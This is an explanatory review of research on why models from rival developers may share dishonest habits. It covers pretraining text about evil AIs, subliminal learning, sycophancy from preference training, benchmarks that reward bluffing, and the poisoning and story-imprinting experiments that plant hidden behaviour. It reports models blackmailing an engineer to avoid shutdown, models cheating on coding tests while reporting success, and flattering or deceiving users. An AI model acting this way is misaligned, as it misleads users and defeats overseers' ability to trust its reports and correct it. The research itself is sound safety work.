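Models could also learn a habit of deceiving from text. People have written about treacherous computers for decades, and a model trained on that writing might act like those computers when a developer gives it the role of an AI assistant. Researchers call this self-fulfilling misalignment, where misalignment means acting against what developers and users intend.

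Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested the idea by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on four versions of the same web text. They removed most writing about AI from one version and left another as it was. To the remaining two they added invented articles and stories, about 1 percent of the total, in which AIs behaved either badly or well. Each model then chose between a good and a bad course of action in 4,174 scenarios involving deception, sycophancy, self-preservation and similar temptations. The added documents covered situations like those in some of the scenarios, and the researchers held the rest back. The models chose the bad action at these rates:

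| Training text | Scenarios like those in the added documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Ordinary text plus well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The first two rows are the most relevant to rival developers, who all start from something like ordinary web text. They are causal evidence that what people write about AI makes a model more likely to choose the bad option. Adding more stories of bad AIs did little further harm. The extra stories made no difference on the held-back scenarios, and after post-training, the model trained on them chose the bad option less often than the model trained on ordinary text. Good examples had a larger and more lasting effect. After post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained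 on good examples chose the bad option 9 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the model trained on ordinary text.

All of this concerns small models choosing between two written options, which is very different from a chatbot misleading a customer. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes an attempt at a more realistic test. OpenAI took a model similar in size to o4-mini, one of its commercial models, and trained one copy on Tice and colleagues' documents about good AIs, another on their documents about bad AIs, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in reasoning and coding, but gave them no safety training.

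On Tice and colleagues' own scenarios, the three copies still differed in the expected order, though by less. On most conversation tests, including a deception test built from real ChatGPT conversations, it made little difference whether the documents had shown good AIs or bad ones. When the copies worked as agents, carrying out tasks with software tools, their average scores did not differ significantly. However, all three had already been trained on web text before the experiment began. OpenAI measured the effect of adding more stories, so its result is weak evidence about what would happen if a developer removed the ones already in that text.

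Anthropic attributes more to stories about AI. In 2025 its researchers reported that models from several companies would sometimes blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces Claude's behavior to a gap in its safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the scenario gave Claude tools and a company's emails. According to the paper, Claude treated this unfamiliar situation as the start of a dramatic story and fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of AIs, "most likely" from science fiction. Anthropic was blunter in public, blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation" (Ars Technica, *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, 2026).

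Two findings support this account. Claude misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. And the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 percent after Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about Anthropic's principles and stories about admirable AIs, although the stories were not about blackmail. The second finding is causal evidence that the text a model is trained on can change its behavior. It doesn't establish that science fiction caused the blackmail, because the training could have reduced blackmail whatever its cause. Nobody has tested that explanation by training a Claude model without science fiction.

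How developers correct inherited habits may matter more to users than where those habits came from. Training Claude on roughly 10,000 examples of declining to misbehave in very similar scenarios reduced misbehavior only from 22 to 15 percent. When the examples also included good reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 percent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which Claude advised people about their own ethical dilemmas, worked just as well. Rival models that don't get such training will keep whatever habits the shared text gave them, so developers' choices can make models trained on the same text behave differently. Kutasov and colleagues warn that other companies' models may respond differently to these methods.

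The AI Futures Project, which wrote the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, thinks this worry is overblown. In *against misalignment as self fulfilling*, it argues that there are already thousands of stories about good and bad AIs and millions about good and bad people, so one more has very little effect, and that developers could filter such text out if it proved harmful. That is a good reason to keep writing about AI risk. But Tice and colleagues' first two rows compare including all writing about AI with including almost none, and the effect was not small.

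The most direct evidence that one text can teach rival models the same deceptive habit comes from *Story Imprinting* (2026). Researchers fine-tuned (briefly trained further) OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.6 on 6,000 short stories about people rather than AIs. In some stories, a helpful character gives good advice until someone insults them, then slips in harmful advice while staying friendly. When just 100 of the stories followed this pattern, GPT-4.1 gave harmful advice in 16 percent of conversations with rude users and in none with polite ones. Kimi showed the same pattern, although even without the stories it sometimes abandoned its safe advice after an insult, apparently because it interpreted the insult as a rejection of the advice.

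Both models learned the habit from the same text, so this evidence is causal. But 6,000 stories at the end of training have far more influence than they would among the billions of pages used in pretraining. In further experiments, models picked up habits more readily from characters who resembled a helpful assistant, so fiction about two-faced human advisers might do as much harm as fiction about robots.

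The internal patterns that could produce such habits appear to form early. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined two families of open models and found patterns associated with "evil" and "sycophantic" behavior in the earliest saved versions. Researchers could still steer the finished models with patterns from pretraining. Pretraining is therefore a plausible common origin, though a model can contain such a pattern without acting on it.

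Rival models trained on the same bad text may not become equally dishonest. In *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025) mixed wrong medical advice into ordinary fine-tuning data for two open models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. They then measured how often each model stuck to its stated beliefs under pressure to say something else. With 1 percent bad examples, Qwen's honesty score fell by 25 percent and Llama's by 8 percent. On a separate test of deception, Qwen became more deceptive with 2 percent bad examples, while Llama needed about 30 percent. The 30 percent figure is rough because Llama's results on that test rose and fell as the share of bad examples increased.

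### Text written by other models

Developers also use distillation, which trains one model (the student) on text written by another (the teacher). If the teacher's text contains a falsehood, the student can learn it as it would from any web page. The student can also learn habits from the text. GPT-4.1 picked up the habit from the stories about vengeful advisers, which a Kimi model wrote. Outsiders can't easily tell how much commercial developers train on each other's output.

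Filtering out the teacher's false statements might not be enough. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues instructed a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it write lists of numbers. They kept only the numbers and fine-tuned a student model on them. The student began to name that animal as its favorite, an effect they called subliminal learning. The effect occurred when teacher and student came from the same pretrained base model and was largely absent otherwise.

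A simplified version of their theory explains why a common starting point helps. A model's behavior depends on its parameters. Let δ be the small change in parameters that gave the teacher its love of cats, and let J describe how the model's answers to number questions respond to small changes in its parameters. The teacher's answers then differ from the original model's by about Jδ. A student that starts from the original parameters and takes one small step toward the teacher's answers changes its own parameters by

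ηJᵀJδ,

where η is the size of the step. The overlap between this change and the teacher's is

δ · ηJᵀJδ = η‖Jδ‖²,

which is never negative. In learning to write the teacher's numbers, the student moves at least partly in the direction that made the teacher love cats. For a student with a different starting point, J is different and the same parameters do different jobs, so nothing guarantees that the step leads toward cats.

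Companies such as OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build their own base models, so by this argument a hidden trait in one company's model should not easily pass into another's through unrelated data. Companies that adapt the same open base model lack this protection, and a customer who switches between their products could find the same hidden trait in both.

Some later experiments support this limit. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that none of three animal preferences transferred between Qwen and OLMo, another open model, in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) tested a skill instead of a preference. A Qwen teacher that was good at counting letters answered unrelated requests, and another copy of Qwen got better at counting letters by training on those answers. Nvidia's Nemotron scored 9.5 percent after the same training, against 9.3 percent for a comparison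 model. Direct practice raised Nemotron's score to 81 percent, so it was capable of learning the skill.

Other studies did find transfer between different models, but it was much weaker than transfer within the same model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, fine-tuned small models many times with different settings and counted the runs in which the student favored the teacher's preferred animal more than any comparison model did. In the Pythia family, 97 percent of runs passed this test when teacher and student were the same model, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. Between Pythia and OLMo, 14 percent passed, with a median gain of 2.5 points. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a similar gap after training students on a million number sequences from a Qwen model that favored cats. A Qwen student named cats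 in 57 to 80 percent of its answers, while a Llama student did so in a few percent.

The limit does not hold for every kind of distillation. A developer can train a student on the probabilities that the teacher gives to every possible next word, which carry much more information than finished text. When Tang and colleagues did this, preferences passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, and students that shared the teacher's starting point had no consistent advantage. In one pairing of a small and a larger Pythia model, though, preferences hardly passed once the researchers excluded animal names from the probabilities, so part of the signal was barely hidden. A rival's chatbot normally returns only finished text, so a developer would need an open model as the teacher for this method.

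The effect is fragile even between copies of one model. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it often vanished when they changed the student's standing instructions after training, and that it disappeared when they adjusted all the student's parameters instead of training a small add-on. Tang and colleagues did get transfer while adjusting all the parameters, so the second finding is disputed.

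These experiments are causal, but they concern favorite animals, trees and colors, and letter counting. None tested whether a habit of deceiving users can pass undetected from one company's model to another's, so for honesty this route remains conjecture. Developers are also unlikely to take number lists from a rival. Ordinary prose is a more realistic route and seems to transmit more. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* cites work from 2026 in which preferences crossed between model families through natural language, and Tang and colleagues note that the researchers had filtered that text first.

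## What shared training methods and human ratings teach

Two developers could train on different text and still build models that mislead people in the same way, because they use similar methods after pretraining. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) describe these methods in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. Most developers train first on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), then on people's choices between answers, and some add tasks that a computer can check. The choices can teach a model to flatter, and the checkable tasks can teach it to cheat and report success.

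### How ratings become flattery

In preference training, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. The developer then trains a second program, the reward model, to predict their choices by giving every answer y a score r(y). Under the usual formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))).

Finally, the developer adjusts the language model so that its answers score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behavior. If the earlier model gave answer y with probability π₀(y), the ideal result of this trade-off is a model that gives it with a probability proportional to

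π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β),

where a smaller β means a weaker penalty.

Suppose a flattering answer and a candid one are otherwise equally good, the earlier model gave each half the time, and raters choose the flattering one 59 percent of the time. The reward model then scores the flattering answer higher by ln(0.59/0.41), or about 0.36. If β is 1, the trained model flatters 59 percent of the time, as often as the raters chose flattery. If β is 0.2, it flatters 86 percent of the time, and if β is 0.1, 97 percent. When β is low, a slight preference among raters leads the model to flatter almost every time, because always giving the preferred answer earns the highest score.

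*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found sycophancy in five AI assistants. It also found that both people and reward models often preferred well-written sycophantic answers.

The 59 percent in the example comes from real ratings. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, graded how agreeable the answers were in three collections of human choices. In many pairs the two answers were equally agreeable. The last column, calculated from their figures, covers only the pairs that differed:

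| Collection | Who chose | More agreeable answer won | Less agreeable answer won | Share won by more agreeable answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers, for Anthropic | 35.5% | 24.9% | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public comparison site | 28.4% | 19.8% | 59% |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | 52% |

Much of this preference is harmless, because an answer that agrees with a user who is right is a good answer. The collections conflict on how raters choose when the user is wrong. When users made invalid claims about morality or relationships, the more agreeable answer's win rate exceeded its loss rate by 23 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and by 3 points in HH-RLHF, but was slightly below it in Community Alignment. A developer can therefore reduce the pressure toward flattery by choosing its raters and their instructions carefully.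 Even good ratings carry some risk, because a model trained on many cases where the user was right may learn to agree with users in general, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out.

Developers also use AI models as raters, often with written criteria, and these raters can teach sycophancy too. Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched 3,602 values for 20 that were likely to make an AI rater favor sycophantic answers. The 20 included appealing values such as supportiveness, empathy and social harmony. They then trained a small Llama model with criteria that either emphasized or played down each value. Emphasizing the values raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others, so the experiment doesn't show that AI raters usually teach sycophancy, only that they can.

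### How often models side with users

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, tested eleven models from seven developers. They calculated the share of approvals among replies that clearly approved or disapproved of something the user had done or planned to do. On questions from people seeking personal advice, human advisers approved 39 percent of the time and the models about 87 percent, more than twice as often. The article gives the overall gap between models and people as 49 percent, but its figures for these questions show that this is a difference in percentage points.

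The models also sided with 51 percent of the people whose behavior a Reddit forum had judged wrong. When users described potentially harmful actions, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a document, the models approved of them 47 percent of the time.

These averages conceal large differences. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), a preprint of the same work, gives the rates for each model, including these six:

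| Model | Approved on advice questions | Approved of potentially harmful actions |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B (Alibaba) | 83% | 22% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 80% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 79% | 29% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 91% | 57% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 91% | 67% |
| DeepSeek-V3 (DeepSeek) | 94% | 71% |

Switching models would have made little difference for everyday advice, since every model approved far more often than people did, but it could have made a big difference for harmful actions. The comparison is rough because each model took a clear position on a different set of statements, and GPT-5 did so on only 8 percent of the harmful ones. And when the researchers counted clear approvals as a share of all replies to the advice questions, two of the eleven models approved less often than people.

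Three experiments with 2,405 participants tested how sycophantic AI replies affect people. Some participants imagined themselves in a dispute they read about, while others discussed a real conflict of their own with a chatbot. Those who got sycophantic replies became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. They also rated the replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, reported more trust in the AI, and in two of the experiments were 13 percent more willing to use it again. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it encourages people to keep using their products.

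The design does not quite support that conclusion. The researchers instructed one chatbot to treat the user's actions as justified and the other to treat them as unjustified, so participants never got a balanced answer. People may well prefer a chatbot that supports them to one that accuses them, even if they don't prefer flattery to a fair answer.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, ran a test closer to the choice developers face. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger, and offered some of them advice from either an ordinary chatbot or one instructed to be more sycophantic. People found the more sycophantic version very slightly less useful and less enjoyable. Developers may already supply about as much flattery as users want, in which case competition would neither increase nor remove it.

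Their experiment also shows that a sycophantic answer doesn't always mislead. The ordinary chatbot raised more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up about a fifth of a standard deviation closer together after using it, apparently because it also gave them useful information. That effect almost disappeared with the more sycophantic chatbot.

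### Whether preference training is the main cause

Most researchers attribute sycophancy to preference training, but few have checked whether models were already sycophantic before it. Yang and colleagues checked this in three small models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers released saved copies from successive stages of training. They tested how often each copy abandoned a correct answer under pressure, agreed with a user's stated opinions, and flattered people who wanted advice.

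Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. Most of the sycophancy was present before that stage. On the advice test, for example, OLMo 3 scored 53 percent after pretraining, 84 percent after supervised fine-tuning, and 88 percent after preference training. The pretrained models also gave way easily under pressure, and supervised fine-tuning made all three more resistant.

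This is good evidence that collecting better ratings won't be enough. Human preferences may still be to blame, because many of the example answers used in supervised fine-tuning were written by larger commercial models that had been through preference training. The small models may have picked up flattery that raters taught another company's model, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out. If this happens widely, developers who copy from the same few models will end up with models that have the same habits, even if the developers share no raters.

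As expected, the researchers found that the answers raters chose activated a pattern of internal activity associated with sycophancy more than the answers they rejected did, in all three model families. But supervised fine-tuning used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training, and it included the datasets that activated the pattern most.

### How rewards for passing tests teach cheating

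When a computer can check an answer, a developer doesn't need human raters. Typically, the model writes a program and the computer runs it against a set of tests. If the program passes, training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did. The tests check only the program's output, so a program that solves the problem earns the same reward as one that recognizes the test inputs and prints the expected outputs.

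Suppose that in 100 attempts at a hard task, a model solves the problem honestly once, passes the tests by cheating 5 times, and fails 94 times. The formula for preference training applies here too, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Honest solutions and cheats earn the same reward, so their ratio stays at 1 to 5 while failures become rarer. As β approaches zero, the model passes every time, but five times out of six by cheating. If the task were easier and the model had started with 50 honest solutions to every 5 cheats, it would end up cheating only one time in eleven. The risk of cheating is therefore greatest on tasks that the model can rarely solve honestly.

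Cheating on a test becomes an honesty failure when the model lets the user believe that the program works. A reward that depends only on the tests does not discourage this. If a rater also scores the model's summary without inspecting the code, a report that all tests passed will probably score higher than an admission that the program handles only the test cases. Even if that report is true, the model has concealed the program's failure on other inputs.

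Every developer that rewards models for passing tests has this problem, but their models may cheat on different tasks. A cheat works only if the test has a gap that allows it, and developers can close those gaps or check the summaries. The shared method makes it likely that rival models will sometimes cheat, but it doesn't determine how often or on which tasks.

Training on checkable tasks can also change how a model treats people. In Yang and colleagues' study, OLMo 3's agreement with users' opinions increased most, by 11.7 percentage points, during this training, which came after preference training. Tülu 3's agreement rose by only 1.5 points at the same stage, and OLMo 3 became slightly less flattering on the advice test, so the effect may be specific to one model.

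### Shared raters, recipes and staff

Some of the other links between developers are well documented. Contractors such as Scale AI and Surge AI have supplied human feedback to several leading developers. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind jointly published an influential early version of preference training in 2017. One of them, Dario Amodei, later co-founded Anthropic, and another, Jan Leike, moved from DeepMind to OpenAI and then to Anthropic. Anthropic released its HH-RLHF ratings publicly, which let Meta's researchers analyze them. The developers of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 published their entire post-training recipes.

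The claim that these links make rival models dishonest in similar ways is only an inference. The same contractor can recruit different people for two clients and give them different instructions, and the three collections of ratings suggest that these choices matter. Someone who moves to a competitor brings knowledge of how to prevent sycophancy as well as habits that cause it. Researchers could test the claim directly by training each copy of a model on ratings that the same contractor had collected for a different developer, then checking whether the copies flattered users on the same questions.

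In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, Dung and Mai (2025) worked out from theory how seven techniques for making AI safe are threatened by seven conditions under which such a technique might fail. They found that three techniques that are cheap and fit easily into current training share almost all their weaknesses: learning from human ratings, learning from AI ratings, and training a strong model under the supervision of a weaker one. On their analysis, replacing human raters with AI raters removes none of the weaknesses of human ratings and adds the risk that the rater and the model will collude.

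One of the shared weaknesses directly affects honesty. All three techniques depend on answers being much easier to judge than to produce. If a rater can't tell whether a claim is true, a convincing falsehood can be rated as highly as the truth. Rival models are therefore most likely to share failures on claims that raters find hard to check, which are also the claims where users most need a second opinion.

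Other techniques have different weaknesses. In AI debate, two models argue opposite sides before a human judge. In representation engineering, researchers find and adjust patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. According to Dung and Mai, the only clear weakness these two techniques share is that a model may behave well in training and differently elsewhere. Developers who relied on different techniques might therefore produce models whose failures are more independent. But Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it compares techniques, not companies. Two companies that use the same technique with different raters can get quite different results.

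### How alike the models are

In the broadest recent comparison, Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 opening messages, each stating a leaning on one of 30 decisions, to 102 models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. Every model gave more arguments for the user's leaning than against it, and on average every model agreed with users and flattered them. The researchers found no significant trend since 2024. A user could not have avoided this bias by switching among the tested models. However, giving more arguments for one side is a mild form of sycophancy and need not leave anyone with a false belief.

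An older experiment suggests that models can also be too positive about the same things. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2024) had models review 742 books and compared the results with readers' reviews on Goodreads. On a scale from 0 to 1, readers' average verdicts of each book covered the whole range, while those of Meta's Llama 2 chat model were mostly above 0.85. The researchers found a similar narrowing in OpenAI's models and suspected that post-training caused it. Someone who asked two such models to review a book that readers hated would probably get two favorable reviews. But the researchers asked for a personalized review, not an honest prediction of whether the user would like the book.

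Post-training also makes models differ. In *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off*, DeTure (2026) asked 115 models to choose a writing prompt for their own enjoyment, then to describe the experience of responding to it. Most models rarely denied having preferences or experiences, but those in Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 family did so in 82 to 95 percent of conversations at both steps. GPT-5.1 rarely denied having preferences when choosing a prompt, but gave a denial 85 percent of the time when later asked about the experience. DeTure regards such denials as trained dishonesty, a contentious view because nobody knows whether these models have experiences. Still, the results show that models from different companies can give opposite answers to the same question about themselves.

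Developers also publish different rules for their models. Anthropic's constitution for Claude mostly explains values and the reasons behind them, while OpenAI's Model Spec relies more on specific instructions and examples. This difference could matter because Kutasov and colleagues found that Claude misbehaved less when its training examples included good reasons. But both documents tell models not to be sycophantic, so on this point the companies differ more in their results than in their stated aims.

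Models from competing labs differ widely in how often they respond sycophantically under pressure. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user press eight models over several messages to endorse a mistaken belief, undeserved praise or an unjustified plan. Grok 4.6 gave sycophantic responses in 26 percent of conversations and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 64 percent. These rates are probably higher than in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the scenarios to provoke sycophancy and favored ones that a DeepSeek model had failed.

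A company's reputation is a poor guide to which model to choose. *Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) compared ten models' replies to people in conflicts at home or at work. Most had low to moderate scores for sycophancy, but an earlier Grok (4.20), DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus scored higher. Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash had one of the lowest rates of approving harmful actions in Cheng and colleagues' tests, while its successor had the highest rate of sycophancy in *FIGS*. The tests measured different things, so these reversals may reflect the questions as much as changes in the models. Either way, someone who switches companies because of last year's results may end up with a more sycophantic model.

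A gap as large as the one in *FIGS* also limits how much two models' failures can overlap. Even if Gemini 3.8 Flash failed in every scenario where Grok 4.6 did, Grok would still have avoided sycophancy in about 59 percent of the scenarios where Gemini was sycophantic. A Gemini user who took the same problem to Grok would therefore often have gotten a franker answer. Switching from Grok to Gemini might not have helped, since Gemini could have failed in every scenario where Grok did.

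## How common benchmarks reward bluffing

Rival developers advertise their models' scores on the same few well-known benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. If the scoring favors a confident guess over "I don't know", every developer has the same reason to build a model that bluffs.

### Why guessing pays

Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models graded this way to students who guess on an exam. If a model's best guess has probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and "I don't know" scores 0, so guessing is the better choice whenever p is above zero. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) points out that even a random guess on a question with four options scores a quarter of a point on average.

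Deducting points for wrong answers changes this. Suppose the test's designers want a model to answer only when its chance of being right is above some threshold t. They can make a wrong answer cost t/(1 − t) points, so that answering earns on average

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t),

which is positive only when p is greater than t. For a threshold of 75 percent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3.) A model that is 60 percent sure would then expect to score 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 and should decline to answer. A model that is 80 percent sure would expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 and should answer.

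The choice of scoring rule can reverse a ranking. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave two OpenAI models the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. The older model, o4-mini, got 20.6 percent right and 76.8 percent wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong, and declined to answer the rest. On accuracy alone, o4-mini ranks higher, although it gave more than three times as many false answers. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses one, GPT-5-mini ranks higher, with −5 points per 100 questions against −56.

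The 2025 paper examined ten benchmarks from prominent leaderboards to see how common accuracy grading is. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". They included SWE-bench, which tests whether models can fix real software problems, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. Google and OpenAI have both published their models' scores on these two. In the tenth, WildBench, a language model rates replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. The grading instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help solve the problem, but 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations (plausible falsehoods). So even on WildBench, "I don't know" could score lower than a partly false answer.

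The 2026 paper also tested what accuracy grading does to a developer that tries to reduce bluffing. The researchers had models from four companies answer each SimpleQA question twice, then check whether their two answers agreed. If the answers conflicted, the model declined to answer. The figures for wrong answers below are calculated from the published scores:

| Model | Right, without the check | Right, with it | Wrong, without the check | Wrong, with it |
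|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check cut false answers by about a third for Claude and by two thirds for the others, but all four models lost accuracy because they sometimes withheld right answers. Any of these companies would have moved down an accuracy leaderboard by adopting the check. This shows that the companies face the same incentive, but not that they have acted on it.

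### Errors that begin in pretraining

Kalai and colleagues also argue that pretraining would produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their proof compares writing true statements with the simpler task of recognizing them. Imagine a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text's source and half random falsehoods. Any language model can sort this pile by accepting the statements to which it gives more than a certain probability. They proved that

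rate of false output ≥ 2 × (rate of sorting errors) − |V|/|E| − δ,

where |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and false statements the model might produce. The last term, δ, is the gap between how often the model produces statements above the cutoff and how often they occur in real text. Falsehoods usually far outnumber truths, and pretraining pushes δ toward zero because it rewards a model for matching the frequencies in its text. If a model can't tell true statements from false ones, it will therefore also write false ones.

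Some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. A model can't work out one person's birthday from other people's birthdays, so if the training text never gives it, the model can't tell the true date from the 364 false ones. The researchers used a method that goes back to Alan Turing to estimate how many such facts a model never saw, based on how many it saw exactly once. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. It will rarely make mistakes about capital cities, because they appear many times.

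A model could avoid these errors by saying "I don't know", but a pretrained model does that only about as often as such answers appear in its training text. Saying it more often would make δ larger. The proof doesn't show that hallucination is inevitable in finished products, because post-training can teach a model to say it much more often than people do in print.

Rival models probably lack many of the same facts, since a birthday that appears once on the web is rare in every developer's training text. But they may give different wrong answers. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. Switching between them would not have helped a user, but comparing their answers would have given good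 reason to doubt all of them. Shared bluffing is therefore a bigger problem for users who switch models than for those who compare them. The exception is questions with only a few possible answers, where independent guesses often match.

### Leaderboards based on votes

Some leaderboards, such as Chatbot Arena, have no answer key. A user types a request, sees replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. The ratings discussed earlier showed that voters there tended to choose the more agreeable reply even when the user's claim was invalid. Like the raters in preference training, voters who can't check a claim may reward a convincing falsehood. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025) warns that developers may also fit their models too closely to the formats and subjects popular on the site.

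*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the Arena let a small group of developers test several versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta, Google and Amazon benefited most. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points, a lead that normally means winning about 64 percent of votes. Some of that gain is luck, because every rating contains random error and the highest of ten is likely to be too high. When the researchers entered several versions on the real site, even identical or nearly identical models gave them an advantage.

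If the versions do differ, picking the most popular one also selects for whatever made it popular, including any flattery or false confidence. This is an inference, since the study measured rankings, not honesty. In 2025 the Arena's operators began adjusting their default rankings for the length and formatting of replies. That reduces the reward for padding, but it doesn't penalize a confident falsehood that is short and plainly formatted.

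### Whether developers respond to the scores

Developers care about their scores. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its Llama 4 Maverick model tuned for conversation in the Arena. It ranked second, while the version Meta released to the public ranked far lower. Developers now advertise low hallucination rates too. Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026) reports that OpenAI changed the hallucination rate in its launch announcement for Astra from 4.2 to 2 percent within hours. OpenAI said it had made fixes to make the numbers its best estimate of the model's performance.

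There is much less evidence that pursuing accuracy scores makes models fabricate more. OpenAI's published results for GPT-4, which the 2025 paper reproduces, show that the model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy after pretraining, but less closely after reinforcement learning. That training had several goals, so the change can't be attributed to benchmarks. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* cites a result by Yin that links training on GSM8K, a benchmark of school math problems, to more hallucination about software tools. This evidence is more direct because the benchmark supplied the reward. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same questions, penalize wrong answers in only one, and compare how often they fabricate. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* says that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations, but that most of them encourage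 guessing.

Models differ in how often they bluff, which is evidence against a strong version of the argument. *KGHaluBench* (2026) tested models' knowledge of people, places and other subjects. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B and Google's Gemma-2-9B each described 38.8 percent of the subjects correctly. Llama admitted ignorance on about half of the rest, so it hallucinated on 30 percent of all questions. Gemma rarely admitted ignorance and hallucinated on 59 percent. Both companies were competing on the same kinds of benchmarks. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though its caution lowered its accuracy on SimpleQA.

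Some false answers aren't guesses. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of someone who asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 meters away. Many models recommend walking because short distances usually go with walking, but the car has to be there. Of 500 such everyday questions, a Gemini model got 18 wrong, a GPT model 44, a Claude model 81 and a DeepSeek model 182. A penalty for wrong answers would prevent few of these errors if the models were confident in their answers. Comparing models' answers would have helped a lot, at least for DeepSeek users. Even if DeepSeek failed on all 18 questions that Gemini did, Gemini was right on 90 percent of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong.

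### Benchmarks that penalize wrong answers

The testing company Artificial Analysis launched a benchmark in November 2025 that scores wrong answers below "I don't know". Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software. Models answer without web access, after reading that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. The main score is

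100 × (right − wrong) / (all questions),

which is equivalent to a threshold of 50 percent. The benchmark also reports a hallucination rate, which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that a model didn't get right. The others are questions that it declined or answered only partly.

At launch, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that refused every question would have come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus came first with a score of 4.8. GPT-5 and Grok 4 answered the most questions correctly, at 39 percent, but their hallucination rates were 81 and 64 percent. Claude 4.5 Haiku answered only 16 percent correctly but outscored GPT-5 because its hallucination rate was 26 percent.

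Scores have risen a lot since then. Claude Fable 5.2 ranks first with a score of 67 on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, released in October 2026. This revision made the test harder by dropping questions that most models had come to answer correctly, so easier questions don't explain the improvement.

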